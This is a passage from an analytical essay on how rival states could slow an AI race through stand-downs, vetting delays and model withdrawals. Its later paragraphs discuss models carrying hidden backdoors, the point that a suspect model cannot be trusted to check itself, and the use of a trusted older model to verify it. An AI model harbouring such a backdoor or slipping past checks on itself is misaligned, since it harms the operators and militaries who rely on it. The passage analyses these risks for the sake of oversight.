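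Even a short delay could be valuable if AI progress were about to accelerate sharply. Hendrycks and Khoja think the first country to automate AI research could leap far ahead of one that had been only months behind. Suppose automation makes research ten times as fast. If the leader automates its research three weeks before its rival, it does 30 weeks' worth of research at the old speed in those three weeks. A two-week stand-down just before automation would cut its lead to one week, in which it would do only ten weeks' worth.

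The same stand-down would do much less for a rival six months behind. The leader would still have 24 weeks at the higher speed before the rival caught up with its method, enough time to do research that would have taken more than four and a half years at the old speed. A short delay near a threshold therefore helps most when the race is already close. It could also help a slower rival, but only if that rival used the time for something else, such as negotiating or preparing a larger attack.

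A rival would find it hard to time the delay well. Managers can stop a training run within minutes, but searching for a spy or vetting staff takes weeks or months to slow a project noticeably. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days to weeks, in which case most of these reactions would come too late. If the recursion took a year, as some projections allow, the delays would have time to add up. The rival would also have to know that the threshold was near, and Arnold doubts that it could.

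The leading project also has an incentive not to halt, and it is least likely to halt when a short stop would help its rival most. Managers who thought that a few weeks would decide who dominated the world might keep training while they investigated.

### When AI does the research

AI already does a large share of the work at the leading companies, by their own account. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take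 a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Both companies benefit from looking advanced. Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed human help.

Automation removes some of the delay that suspicion causes among people. Models don't resign, wait for security clearance or hide a mistake because they fear a purge. A company can test one model and run thousands of copies, but it has to vet each engineer separately. If fewer people work on the project, investigators have fewer people to suspect, and rules that exclude foreign citizens slow the project less. Models can also review code and data much faster than people can, so a search for tampering may end sooner.

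But when rules require a person's approval, the wait takes up a larger share of a fast project's time. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, plus one day waiting for approval. The wait is about 9 per cent of the total. If AI completes the experiment in one day and approval still takes a day, the wait is half the total. A company could let another model approve routine requests, but then it would have to trust that model.

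Suspicion of the model itself could stop far more work at once than suspicion of one engineer, because the company can suspend that engineer alone, but every copy of the model may have the same fault. If AI multiplies the speed of research by *m*, a company that withdraws its models for *L* months loses *L* × (1 − 1/*m*) months of progress at the AI-assisted pace. The loss is half the length of the withdrawal if AI doubles the speed of research, and nine-tenths if AI makes research ten times as fast, because people working without AI would then make only a tenth as much progress.

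How long the model stays withdrawn depends on who or what can check it. Engineers can't rely on a suspect model to check itself. Suppose people would need 60 days to check its code and training data, while an older model they still trust could do it in 15. At ten times the normal speed of research, the company would lose 54 days in the first case and 13.5 in the second. Keeping an older model in working order could therefore prevent most of the delay.

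Delaney suggests that a rival could insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off) into an American model, or just claim to have done so. Either might make military commanders unwilling to trust the model with sensitive work. This would delay the use of AI more than its development, but a lead in AI brings little military advantage if the military won't use it.

Merely claiming to have planted a backdoor is unlikely to work for long. Any rival can easily make such a claim, and a government that withdrew its models every time would let its enemies stop its work whenever they liked. To be believed, the rival would probably have to demonstrate the backdoor or reveal details that only an intruder could know, which would help engineers find and remove it. A real backdoor that nobody mentions causes no indirect delay, because nobody reacts to it. It could do worse harm later,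 though. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyber-attack had already compromised it.
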